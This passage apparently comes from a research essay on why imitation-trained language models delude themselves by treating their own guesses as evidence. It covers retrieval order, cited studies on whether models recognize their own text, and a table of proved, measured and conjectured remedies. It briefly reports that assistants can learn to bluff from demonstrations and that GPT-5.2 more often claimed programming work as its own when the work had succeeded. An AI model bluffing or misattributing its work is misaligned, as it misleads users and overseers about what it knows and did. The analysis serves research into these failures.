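Another remedy is to add the hidden variable to the context, since it causes no delusion once the learner can see it. For the review, a photograph of the novel's cover or a search of the customer's recent purchases would supply it. Unlike the other remedies, this one requires no further training if somebody puts the information in the prompt.

The order matters, however. Suppose Adams and Baker are equally likely, reviewers name the right author 99% of the time, and a purchase record is right 95% of the time. If the model reads a record that names Baker before it writes anything, it gives Baker a probability of 95%. If it has already guessed Adams and treats that guess as a reviewer's statement, the two names have weights of

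Adams: 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495

Baker: 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095.

The model then assigns Adams a probability of 84%, even though its only real evidence points to Baker. Searching should therefore help a deluded model much more before it commits to an answer than afterward.

Retrieval also can't supply what nobody recorded, so Gao's objection that people leave out implicit knowledge applies here too. Extra input can even worsen causal confusion, as it did for the driving network that received the car's past positions.

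### Can models recognize their own words?

If a model could tell which tokens it had written, it could in principle stop using them as evidence. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a token x and its self-written version, do(x), as different symbols. Three binary tokens then have 64 possible histories instead of 8, and the model has to learn the right prediction for each.

Chat formats already label the assistant's turns, but the label helps only if training also includes text that the model itself wrote, followed by what turned out to be true. During supervised fine-tuning, someone else writes the assistant's turns, often a person who knew the answer, so the model can wrongly learn that whatever appears under its own label is well informed.

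Post-training teaches models to respond differently to their own text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five post-trained models read answers to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some by the other models. Every model had the lowest *entropy* on its own answers, meaning its next-token predictions were spread over fewer likely options. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion.

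The same study also followed OLMo-3 32B through its training. The base model was equally sure of its own text and other models' text. After supervised fine-tuning, it was surer of its own text, but only in turns labeled as the assistant's. Preference training extended the effect to unlabeled text, and reinforcement learning increased it. The first two of these three stages used text from other sources, so a model doesn't have to train on its own output to become surer of it.

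Models can sometimes report that they didn't write a text. G. and Lindsey asked Llama 70B to think of a food but began its answer for it with "Haggis is". The model usually reported that somebody had inserted those words. It stopped doing so when they altered its stored representation of the question to match a request to describe haggis. Evidently, the model compares the text with the topic it was going to choose. A base model has less to compare the text with, because its choice of topic is much more open.

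In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted models' usual preferences, for example between small and big-budget video games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written. With stronger prompting, it recognized 95% of those placed in its reasoning. But the models' answers depended partly on superficial cues, such as writing style and hidden formatting, and GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim programming work as its own if the work had succeeded.

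These abilities could support a remedy for self-delusion, but neither study tested for one. A model that has just written "Adams" should be more confident about its next words, because it has information about what it was going to write, but no more confident about who wrote the book. Lower entropy could reflect either kind of confidence. An experimenter could separate them by asking the model for the probability that Adams wrote the book, once after the model has guessed the name and once after a customer has supplied it.

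### What assistants have that base models lack

A base model is trained without feedback on its own text, penalties for wrong answers or a consistent label for its own words. Users can give it more context and delete mistakes from its output, but it will still continue from the remaining guesses as if a writer had stated them.

Developers already apply several of these remedies to most assistants. The assistants learn first from demonstrations, which can teach them to bluff, and then from preferences, rewards or a teacher's scores on their own answers. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), more than ten specialized teachers scored the answers of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra during training. Many assistants can also search the web. Counterfactual teaching is the main remedy missing from standard training, although self-distillation comes close.

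In the table, "proved" means proved under the assumptions of the theorem in question, which real language models may not meet.

| Failure | Proved | Measured | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding error | Expert feedback on the learner's own situations (DAgger) limits the loss | On-policy distillation improved mathematics scores, and corrected attempts improved web agents | Outcome rewards explain why reasoning models ignored earlier errors in some tests |
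| Causal confusion | The loss is limited if the expert often visits the situations the learner reaches | Choosing inputs by reward or expert queries helped in simulated control tasks | Outcome rewards would remove misleading cues in language models |
| Self-delusion | Counterfactual teaching and exact retraining on real results remove it | Feedback on the learner's own actions worked in bandits, and retraining worked on a simulated padlock | Retrieval, informed teachers and labels on self-written text would reduce it in language models |
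| Asking or declining too rarely | Penalties for wrong answers make declining the better choice when the model is unsure | Rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers | An informed teacher and the reverse divergence would make a student ask more often |
| Predictor-policy incoherence | Repeated retraining on wins leads to optimal play | Retraining improved play at tic-tac-toe, but incoherence didn't fall steadily | Ordinary assistant training already reduces it |
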